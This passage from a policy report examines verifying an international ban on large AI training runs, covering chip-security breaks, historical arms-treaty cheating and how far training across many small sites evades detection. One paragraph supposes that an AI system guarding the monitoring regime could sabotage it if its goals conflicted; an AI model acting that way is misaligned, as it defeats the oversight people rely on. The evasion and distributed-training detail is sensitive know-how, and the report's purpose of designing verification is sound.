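The assumed adversary also affects which chips are safe to leave with a violator. Some chips that run finished models lack operations that training needs. Scher and Thiergart think that this could be a useful barrier under domestic law, but that a highly competent state could probably work around it. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of their report adds that some verification tools would be excessive for domestic law, since companies are generally less adversarial than states and less willing to break the rules.

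There is reason to distrust the security features built into chips even without assuming a highly capable state. Baker and colleagues describe several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated leading manufacturers' security features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. If an attacker near the bottom of RAND's scale can do that, an OC5 state should be more than able to.

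### What a state still lacks

A well-resourced state can't produce AI chips quickly just by spending money. Few factories can make them, so Scher and Thiergart think tracking the specialised machinery could prevent secret production for years. They expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips, "if they have the chips to begin with". A government with no hidden stock from before the treaty would have to take chips that inspectors were already counting.

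A state also needs people who know how to train large models. Barnett's point that few researchers can advance the frontier applies even to rich states. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A secret project could manage with fewer people, since it has no product to launch and could copy published methods. OpenAI listed only 85 "core contributors". Stealing methods would also help, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

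A government has ways to keep the staff quiet. Baker and colleagues describe a small, carefully vetted group under constant surveillance as a serious obstacle to any verification method that relies on people talking. But a violator that also tampers with monitoring equipment needs more accomplices, such as engineers who can find flaws in the equipment or alter a chip's design.

Secrecy also slows the work. If rival governments suspected a forbidden training run, finding it would be one of their top priorities, so the violator would have to protect its project against other states' OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting training methods at this level would involve isolated and shielded rooms, government vetting, limits on travel and communication, and strict rules about who may know what. They expect such measures to change how an organisation works and to hamper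 its researchers. Large training runs need a lot of troubleshooting, which is harder when the people who understand different parts of the system are not allowed to talk to one another.

A violator has to stay hidden, so it can't use all of its capabilities. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which don't help a state that wants its rivals to believe it is obeying the treaty. The system overview draws on a theory of "covert adversaries" from cryptography. A single failure may expose a secret violator, while an openly hostile attacker can fail and keep trying. Random checks can therefore deter a secret violator without catching every attempt.

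This advantage is limited because a state can rehearse its attacks on copies of the monitoring equipment until they work reliably. If an attack still fails, the state can blame a malfunction, and the verifier may not be able to prove otherwise. The system overview calls for an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating, but doesn't yet include one.

### AI agents as extra staff

The numbers in RAND's scale refer to human experts, and Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that AI could make those numbers obsolete. If AI systems could do the work of human experts, operations on the scale of OC5 could become far more common, and a top-priority state operation might use 100,000 AI systems instead of 1,000 people. Governments that cannot mount an OC5 operation today might then be able to, and a treaty's verifiers would have to guard against more than a few great powers.

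By late 2026 this change has begun. AI agents work in large teams, and the best models are much better at exploiting software flaws than those of two years ago. The system overview already assumes that state attackers will have help from AI.

AI agents don't supply every capability in the definition of OC5, though. They can take over software and engineering work much sooner than they can replace a spy who has spent ten years inside a supplier, or a government's power to intercept communications. A newcomer with many agents might match a great power at breaking into computers and still be far behind at tampering with a shipment of chips.

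AI agents would reduce the number of people who could reveal a secret training project. Baker and colleagues expect this to weaken whistleblower programmes and interviews, although a project would still need human leaders and people to build and maintain its sites. The strictest draft treaty does little to prevent states from using agents this way, because running an existing model remains legal. A state could run its agents on declared chips and keep its hidden chips for training, unless inspectors also checked what the agents were working on.

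Verifiers could also use AI agents to search their own equipment for flaws before an adversary finds them, or to go through more records than human inspectors could read. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it could disclose what they had done.

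It is unclear whether advances in AI help verifiers or attackers more. Scher and Thiergart write that verifiers can update some of their methods as AI improves, but that others depend on hardware that takes a long time to replace. An attacker can try a better model the day they get it, while a flaw built into millions of chips may remain for years. Scher and Thiergart also worry that advanced AI might break the encryption that monitoring systems rely on, or find new ways to make chips outside the monitored factories. An AI system used to guard the regime could also sabotage it if its goals conflicted with the treaty's. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design safeguards now that would hold against superintelligent AI.

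A working ban would slow this contest, because it would also hold back the models available to attackers. But a state that had already trained a forbidden model in secret could use that model to help hide its next training run.

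## How have states cheated on earlier arms treaties?

Governments have secretly broken arms treaties through projects that needed large technical staffs and had plausible civilian explanations. The record includes only violations that were discovered, so it probably makes cheating look harder than it is.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it while starting a new weapons programme based on genetic engineering. By the late 1980s the programme had about 50 institutes and 60,000 staff, according to *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise, did much of the work. It had 32,000 employees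 and 40 facilities, according to *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999).

Both staff figures seem to come from Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, since GAO's figure comes from a former deputy head. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported growing questions about Alibek's reliability, partly because he had said in 2003 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Officials still valued his account of the Soviet programme.

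Western governments had reason to suspect that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme from 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. But FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes a description of their intelligence in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value". The intelligence improved in the 1980s, yet American and British leaders confronted Moscow only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had run for about 17 years. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to it in 1992.

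This counts against MIRI's view that a violator is highly unlikely to keep a large training project secret. The Soviet programme stayed secret partly because few of the 60,000 knew much about it. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme was classified above nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, about 30 were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. Others must have guessed, but the state controlled the press and the borders. Any estimate of how soon insiders will talk should therefore count only the people who understand the project and can reach someone outside.

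The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but Zilinskas writes that many Soviet officials didn't believe it had, and that the KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing such weapons. Convincing inspections in the United States would have removed one argument for the Soviet programme, though the generals had others.

The convention had no inspections, so the case doesn't show whether inspectors would have found the programme. The visits after Pasechnik defected are more informative. In January 1991 an American and British team went to four institutes he had described. Kelly (2002) writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* that long negotiations over the terms of the visits gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute they closed laboratories on the pretext of quarantine. At another they said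 that some milling machines were for grinding salt. At Vector, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them.

In 1992 Russia agreed to let the United States and Britain visit any non-military biological site. On visits in 1993 and 1994, they found large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. But the visitors could choose only four sites, and Russia counted a neighbouring building as a separate site if it had a different legal owner. Russia never let them into its military laboratories.

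American companies were also reluctant to host visits. Kelly reports that the drug company Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and admitted Russian visitors only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. AI companies would have the same worry. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the United States then tried to abolish the negotiating group less than two hours before a conference was due to end.

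### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

International inspectors visited Iraq, but they looked only at what it declared. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to report its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Inspectors came to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. The buildings they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*), and Iraq did much of its secret work in other buildings there. The secret programme went undetected for a decade, according to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004).

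Iraq's programme aimed to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (Dillon and Baute) puts the programme's cost at more than $3 billion. One large enrichment plant was close to starting up and a second was under construction. Together they would have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb.

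Iraq spent most of the money on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used them in the 1940s and then switched to a cheaper process. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts discounted the possibility that Iraq would use such a slow and inefficient method. Thorne points out that modern computers and magnets had made calutrons more practical for anyone who didn't mind the expense. Iraq's choice supports Scher and Thiergart's warning that a state may use methods that companies reject as inefficient.

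Iraq's secret nuclear program was exposed because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, after which the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. The first team, in May, found that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings and scattered debris to hide what had been there. It also noticed that Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, had a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Then a defector revealed that Iraq had calutrons, which enrich uranium, and reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs.

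The discs were calutron magnets. When inspectors followed them to an army camp, guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team arrived unannounced at the next camp, where guards again refused to let them in, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues caught up with it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment. On 7 July, less than two months after the first inspection began, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium.

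In September, inspectors searched two buildings in Baghdad and found trunks of technical reports that proved the weapons work. The IAEA still lacked a full picture until 1995. That August, Hussein Kamel, the official who had supervised the programme, fled to Jordan, and Iraq hurriedly released more documents before he could reveal what was in them. The documents included a plan to make a first bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Although the inspectors had almost unlimited powers in a defeated country, they took two months to prove that Iraq had cheated and four years to learn how far it had got.

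### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz under rules much like those that had failed in Iraq. An exiled opposition group exposed the site in August 2002. Iran had dug underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The construction wasn't clearly a violation, because Iran's agreement with the IAEA required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had also imported uranium and used it to test centrifuges, both without telling inspectors. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had acknowledged working on centrifuge enrichment for 18 years.

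Iran's second plant, Fordow, lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom and has room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. American, British and French intelligence services had been watching the site for years before Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the three countries announced that they knew of it.

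In 2003 Iran had accepted a stricter rule, which required it to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The IAEA rejected Iran's claim in 2007 to have dropped that commitment. Iran said it began work on its Fordow enrichment plant that same year, though satellite images suggested an earlier start. But other governments knew about the plant before it had enriched any uranium.

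Fordow was about a sixteenth of the planned size of Natanz and much better protected. This fits the prediction that a violator will choose smaller sites when large ones are too exposed, except that Iran built one fortified site rather than many ordinary ones. Iran said it wanted a plant that could survive an air attack, so avoiding detection may not have been its only reason for building Fordow.

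### Looking for what a state has not declared

After Iraq, the IAEA's members accepted that checking declared material was not enough. In 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. A state that adopts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, its nuclear research, the equipment it makes and exports, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if the building is on a site they are already visiting. They can also swab surfaces and test for microscopic particles of uranium.

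Baute thinks Iraq couldn't have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. But the protocol binds only states that adopt it, and Dillon and Baute complained in 2001 that few had. Most states have now adopted it. Iran signed it in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2006, three years before it disclosed Fordow.

The IAEA also began to evaluate each state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency's analysts compare what the state reports and what inspectors find with information from other sources, such as trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and other governments. They reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A large purchase of special steel may mean little by itself, but it matters if the state has declared no use for it. For AI, analysts could compare a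 country's chip purchases with its declared data centres and its electricity use.

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. A public database of open information was among the easiest to create, because researchers could start one without any government's permission. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre were much less feasible, because nobody yet has the authority to demand them.

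In an early success for closer checking, IAEA inspectors quickly caught North Korea making a false declaration, but they couldn't make it correct the declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel on one occasion. Within months, samples showed that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

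### When the suspicion was wrong

Verification also has to clear states that are not cheating. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and stayed out for nearly four years. During that time, Baute writes, people took "every possible speculation" at face value. Satellite images couldn't settle whether nuclear work had resumed, and defectors could embellish or invent stories that nobody was able to check. From May 2002 the IAEA reviewed all contracts for exports to Iraq, but these reviews and reports of secret purchases were far from enough to establish what was happening inside the country.

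When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, they took about three months to deal with most of the concerns governments had raised. On 7 March 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, although they needed more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led survey that followed found no revived programme either.

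The inspectors were right, but they didn't persuade the governments that had already decided otherwise. Baute thinks this was partly because the IAEA had done little to publicise its earlier results. The case also shows why defectors can't replace inspectors, even though defectors provided the decisive information about the Soviet Union and much of it about Iraq in 1991.

### The theory of the muffled explosion

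Diplomats negotiating a nuclear test ban had to account for a method of evasion that nobody had yet tried. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and designed a network of about 170 seismic stations on land to detect underground explosions. The next year, Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would push much less hard on the surrounding rock, which could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

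The United States tested whether an underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion, using a salt dome in Mississippi. An explosion in 1964 created the cavity, and a smaller explosion inside it in 1966 produced a seismic signal about 70 times weaker than it would have in solid salt. The method worked, though not as well as the first calculations suggested. It also becomes impractical for large bombs, since the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the power of the explosion.

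Long before that experiment, the theory had strengthened American demands for more seismic stations and for inspections on Soviet soil. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground testing legal. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand underground tests. Verification wasn't the only obstacle to a full ban, but in hindsight the risk of a few small secret tests seems less serious than the testing that the treaty allowed.

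The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations, sensors for sound and radioactivity, and on-site inspections over areas of up to 1,000 square kilometres. It has never entered into force, so no inspections can take place, but most of the stations are running. They detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than a kiloton.

Distributed training plays a similar role in the debate over AI. The history of test bans suggests measuring how well it works at each size, and comparing the violations it might allow with what states would do without a treaty.

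### What New START's inspectors could do

New START, a US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, is often cited as a precedent for short-notice inspections. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the other eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons.

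Under New START, inspectors at a missile base chose one missile, counted its warheads and compared the number with a list the other side had provided, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In the treaty's first year, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their yearly inspections and exchanged about 1,800 notifications about their weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*.

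Small random samples can deter states from lying about the items they declare. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The same approach could help check declared chips. But inspectors couldn't use their 18 visits to search the country for secret bases. To find those, each side relied on satellites and other national technical means, which work well for missile silos and submarines. Even in the easiest case in Parshall's table, inspectors would need 77 visits a year to search for hidden chips.

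Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended. Donald Trump said in January 2026 that if it expired, it expired, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. New START therefore shows that two rivals can accept regular inspections of their most sensitive weapons, but that either can end them when relations worsen.

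### How far the comparison with chips holds

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres and gives precedents from other fields, including IAEA satellite monitoring and American checks on arms exports. Some of these apply to AI better than others.

Nuclear inspectors can find uranium particles with a swab long after the equipment has gone, but AI chips emit no radiation and leave no such residue. Chips are also easier to move. Iraq needed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles for its enrichment equipment, whereas 1,000 H100s in standard servers weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit on one or two lorries. A three-day delay at the gate would therefore harm an AI inspection even more. The power supply and cooling would be harder to remove, and might reveal a site as the electricity supply at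 Tarmiya did. But they would show only that the building had held many computers, not what the computers had been doing.

AI is closer to biology in this respect. GAO notes that the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and Soviet officials had an innocent explanation for almost everything the visitors saw. A government could likewise say its chips were running chatbots or forecasting the weather. Inspectors would need a way to test that explanation, such as records they could check against the machines.

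The chip supply gives AI verifiers an advantage over earlier arms inspectors. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, and Iraq extracted some of its uranium from the ore for a fertiliser plant. Nobody can make advanced AI chips in either of these ways, so verifiers who watch the factories can estimate how many chips a country should have and ask where any missing ones are. The IAEA's experience with Iraqi contracts suggests that purchase records can show inspectors where to look but can't replace a visit. Records also can't account for chips whose purchase nobody recorded, and millions of chips are already in use.

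The biggest difference may be how much time verifiers have. The Soviet programme ran for about 17 years before a senior scientist defected, Iraq's for about ten before the Gulf War exposed it, and Iran's centrifuge work for about 17 before the exiles revealed it. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a violator gains a meaningful advantage. Rahman estimates that the longest secret training run worth doing under a treaty would take about two years. If exposure took as long as it did in these earlier cases, the run would be over years before anyone found out.

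Those long delays occurred when inspectors had no right to look for undeclared work, or no right to enter at all. A treaty that gave them these rights from the start should lead to faster detection. The fastest result was Iraq's admission within two months, but this came after Iraq had lost a war and inspectors had learned where to go from a defector and aerial photographs. No inspectorate has yet shown it can find a hidden programme that quickly in a great power that still controls its own territory.

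## How well does training across many small sites work?

Dispersal helps a violator only if chips in different places can train one model without fast cables between them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors with ordinary internet connections trained a model with 72.7 billion weights. That run was about a thousand times smaller than the largest commercial run of 2025. The main evidence on larger runs over slow connections is a simulation by Rahman, in which the disadvantage of dispersal grows steeply with the size of the run.

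### Why training normally needs fast links

In each step of a training run, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors. Developers usually use data parallelism, which means they keep many copies of the model and give each copy its own share of the batch. The chips must average the gradients from all the copies before the next step to keep the copies identical.

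A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each copy is split across many chips. In pipeline parallelism, some chips hold the first layers of the network and pass their results to chips that hold the next layers. In tensor parallelism, several chips split the calculations for a single layer. Chips that share a copy must exchange data many times in every training step.

Internet connections are far slower than the links data centres use for training. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second, and between servers at tens of gigabytes. A typical internet connection carries hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of the speed between servers. Messages also take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive over the internet, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre. Avraham and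 colleagues estimate that one exchange of gradients over a home connection would take tens of minutes for a model with a few billion weights, while a step in a data centre can take less than a second.

The other problem is that one breakdown can stop the whole run, because every chip waits for all the others. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta owned the cluster, so it could swap the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. Someone training across distant sites with unreliable connections would have to restart much more often.

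### Sending less data, less often

The solution is to let the copies drift apart for a while. Rahman traces the idea to local SGD, which Stich described in 2019 (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way of adjusting weights in small steps). In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it into DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication training". It works in cycles:

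1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site m trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text and ends with weights θₘ.
3. The sites send one another their changes, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and average them to get Δ.
4. Every site updates the shared weights to θ − αΔ, where α sets the size of the update, and the cycle starts again.

DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This gives a better model than plain averaging. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, so total traffic falls by a factor of H.

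Covenant-72B shows how much this saves. At full precision, the changes to 72.7 billion weights take up about 290 gigabytes. Each participant had at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips and needed about 40 seconds for a step. Lidin and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, at which the arithmetic is as follows:

- **Exchange at every step.** 40 seconds of training, then almost six hours of uploading. The chips work 0.2% of the time.
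- **Exchange every 30 steps.** 20 minutes of training, then the same six hours. The chips work 5% of the time.
- **Exchange every 30 steps, with compression.** 20 minutes of training, then about two and a half minutes of uploading. The chips work 89% of the time.

The compression method, SparseLoCo, sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes. It rounds each to two bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position, which shrinks an update 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes. Each site stores whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so most of that information still arrives, but later.

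Lidin and colleagues report an even better result, with only 70 seconds of communication per cycle and chips working 94.5% of the time. These figures don't fit the connection speeds they give. Uploading alone would take twice the reported time, and each participant also had to download the updates of up to 19 others, which takes ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second. The chips would work only about 62% of the time. Either the connections were faster or the updates were smaller than described. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the method, because sites can also keep training while the data are in transit.

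That overlap is one of the improvements in Streaming DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Clark describes two others in *Import AI 398*, a newsletter on AI research. The sites exchange one part of the model at a time, which avoids sudden peaks in traffic, and they send their changes as 4-bit numbers. Together, the three improvements reduced the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold. The researchers trained models with 35 million to 4 billion weights and found almost no loss of quality. Their results for larger models, up to 100 billion weights, came from simulations.

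Streaming DiLoCo still made every site keep pace with the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, removes this requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, once enough have responded, and gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. The team simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. A single system that could drop its broken parts did useful work 40% of the time, while a system split into 16 independent groups did so 86% of the time. The physical experiments used only about a thousand chips.

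A small secret run hardly needs protection against breakdowns. At the failure rate Meta experienced, a run on 32 chips would have a breakdown about every two months. A run on 75,000 chips would have one about every 40 minutes, which would make it impractical to wait for repairs each time.

### What people have trained this way

The first four runs in the table used ordinary internet connections, and the last two are conventional runs for comparison. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from. Most of the FLOP figures come from the rule that training takes six operations per weight per token.

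| Model | Date | Weights | Tokens | Size of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Marin 535B (conventional) | Begun August 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion active per token | 18 trillion | About 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
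| Grok 4 (conventional) | 2025 | – | – | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Covenant-72B seems to be the largest model trained over the internet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, found nothing larger on this kind of infrastructure, and Pluralis-8B, which came a month later, was much smaller. But Covenant-72B used less than half the computation that the strictest draft treaty would forbid. Marin, an open project, is more than five times as big as Covenant-72B, and Hall (2026) calls it the team's largest yet in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Grok 4 was the largest run to date when Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* used it for comparison in 2025.

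The earliest of these models were poor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience 24%. Covenant-72B scored 67%, slightly more than LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. That is real progress, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for such differences.

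Pluralis-8B offers a fairer test, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a conventional run of the same model. The distributed version ended up almost as good and used its chips 63% as efficiently. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most with consumer graphics chips, and machines left the run 607 times. No machine held more than one of the model's seven stages, so the run depended on pipeline parallelism over the internet. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues had called it an open question whether this could work with so little communication. It now works for a small model, on chips with a combined rated speed of about 40 H100s.

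A state would have an easier job than these projects in some ways. Covenant-72B accepted work from strangers, so it had to score their updates and reject bad ones. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each cycle and 17 had theirs used. A government's sites would have no reason to cheat one another, and the government could give them all the same equipment. But the open projects could discuss their problems in public and recruit anyone who wanted to help. Covenant-72B's nodes also had eight B200s each, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which is somewhat more than the strictest draft would leave unregistered.

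Companies meanwhile train much larger models across a few enormous sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that the biggest clusters were outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to connect them across regions. This shows that distance alone does not prevent frontier training across several sites, but it is little evidence about training across hundreds of small sites on ordinary connections, which no public experiment has tried at anything near that scale.

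### A simulation of larger runs

Rahman's simulator estimates how far a violator could get under the strictest draft's rules. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, a connection of 100 megabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds. The model starts from throughput, the total FLOP the chips perform, and corrects it twice:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local, the "local-equivalent compute", is the FLOP that a single-site run would need to make the same progress. The efficiency factor η is the product of several smaller factors, one for each source of loss. Exchanging updates only every H steps lowers efficiency by 2 to 10%, and compressing the updates lowers it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different text, because a compromise between several good solutions can be worse than any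 of them. The factor for averaging ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. If a model is too big for one site and is split across several, compressing the results they pass to each other also reduces accuracy somewhat.

The quality factor χ corrects for models of the wrong size. A fixed amount of computation produces the best model when training uses somewhat over 20 tokens of text per weight. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the DeepMind model used to establish it. Small sites have only enough memory for small models, so a long run trains them on far too much text for their size. C_quality is the amount of Chinchilla-optimal, single-site training that would produce an equally good model.

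The smallest case has two sites with 16 H100s each, running for 740 days, the longest run that Rahman thinks worthwhile under the treaty:

- 32 chips × 740 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.05 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- 2.05 × 10⁹ × 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of throughput
- 1.6 × 10²⁴ × 0.80 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of local-equivalent compute
- With χ at 0.98, the quality-adjusted figure is also about 1.3 × 10²⁴.

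The next table gives the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each target. Costs cover chips, servers and networking, but not buildings, electricity or staff.

| Target for local-equivalent compute | Sites | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $31 million |
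| 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $3.8 billion |

Going from the second row to the last multiplies the cost by more than 120, but the quality-adjusted compute by only about three.

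### How fast the chips really run

The smallest case assumes that each H100 reaches an optimistic 7.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which requires 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chip's rated speed. With 16-bit arithmetic at the same 40%, the two sites would reach only 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, short of the target.

Recent runs did worse than that. The batch size and timings that Lidin and colleagues give imply that the chips that trained Covenant-72B ran at about 24% of their rated 16-bit speed, even counting only the time they spent computing. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives 11 racks of 72 chips and about three months for the Marin run, which implies roughly 20%. Per H100-equivalent, both speeds are less than a third of what Rahman assumes.

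At such speeds, a violator would need around eight sites instead of two and spend $6 million or $7 million instead of $1.6 million. A state could still easily afford this. The simulation hardly extrapolates here, since people have already trained a model almost as large with 20 copies. The strictest draft also counts the operations that chips actually perform, so a run can violate it before producing a model worth 10²⁴ FLOP. It therefore seems safe to say that a few small sites could violate the strictest draft.

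The largest case has the opposite problem. It uses 75,296 H100s, and if they ran for the full 740 days, each averaged only about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. That is less than 3% of its rated speed and a fifteenth of the speed in the smallest case, probably because the model no longer fits on one site. The simulator splits each copy between two sites, which must exchange results in every step, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for the connection.

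Much of the $3.8 billion would therefore pay for idle chips, and faster connections would save a lot of money. In Rahman's comparison for the 10²⁵ FLOP run, the cost falls from $2.8 billion with connections of 10 megabits per second to $119 million with 30, $31 million with 100 and $13 million with 1,000. A state can give its sites good connections, so it could probably reach 10²⁶ FLOP for less than $3.8 billion. How much less is unclear, because Rahman published no such comparison for the larger run.

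### How far the simulation can be trusted

The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model. The 10²⁶ FLOP case has 2,353 copies with 180 billion weights each, about 150 times as many copies as the largest experiment. Covenant-72B gave Rahman a useful check on compression and communication, but it had only 20 copies, so it couldn't show what happens when thousands are synchronized. Rahman says the extrapolations are mostly pessimistic, but that the exact values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. With more cautious assumptions about splitting a model among eight sites, the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site network falls by about half.

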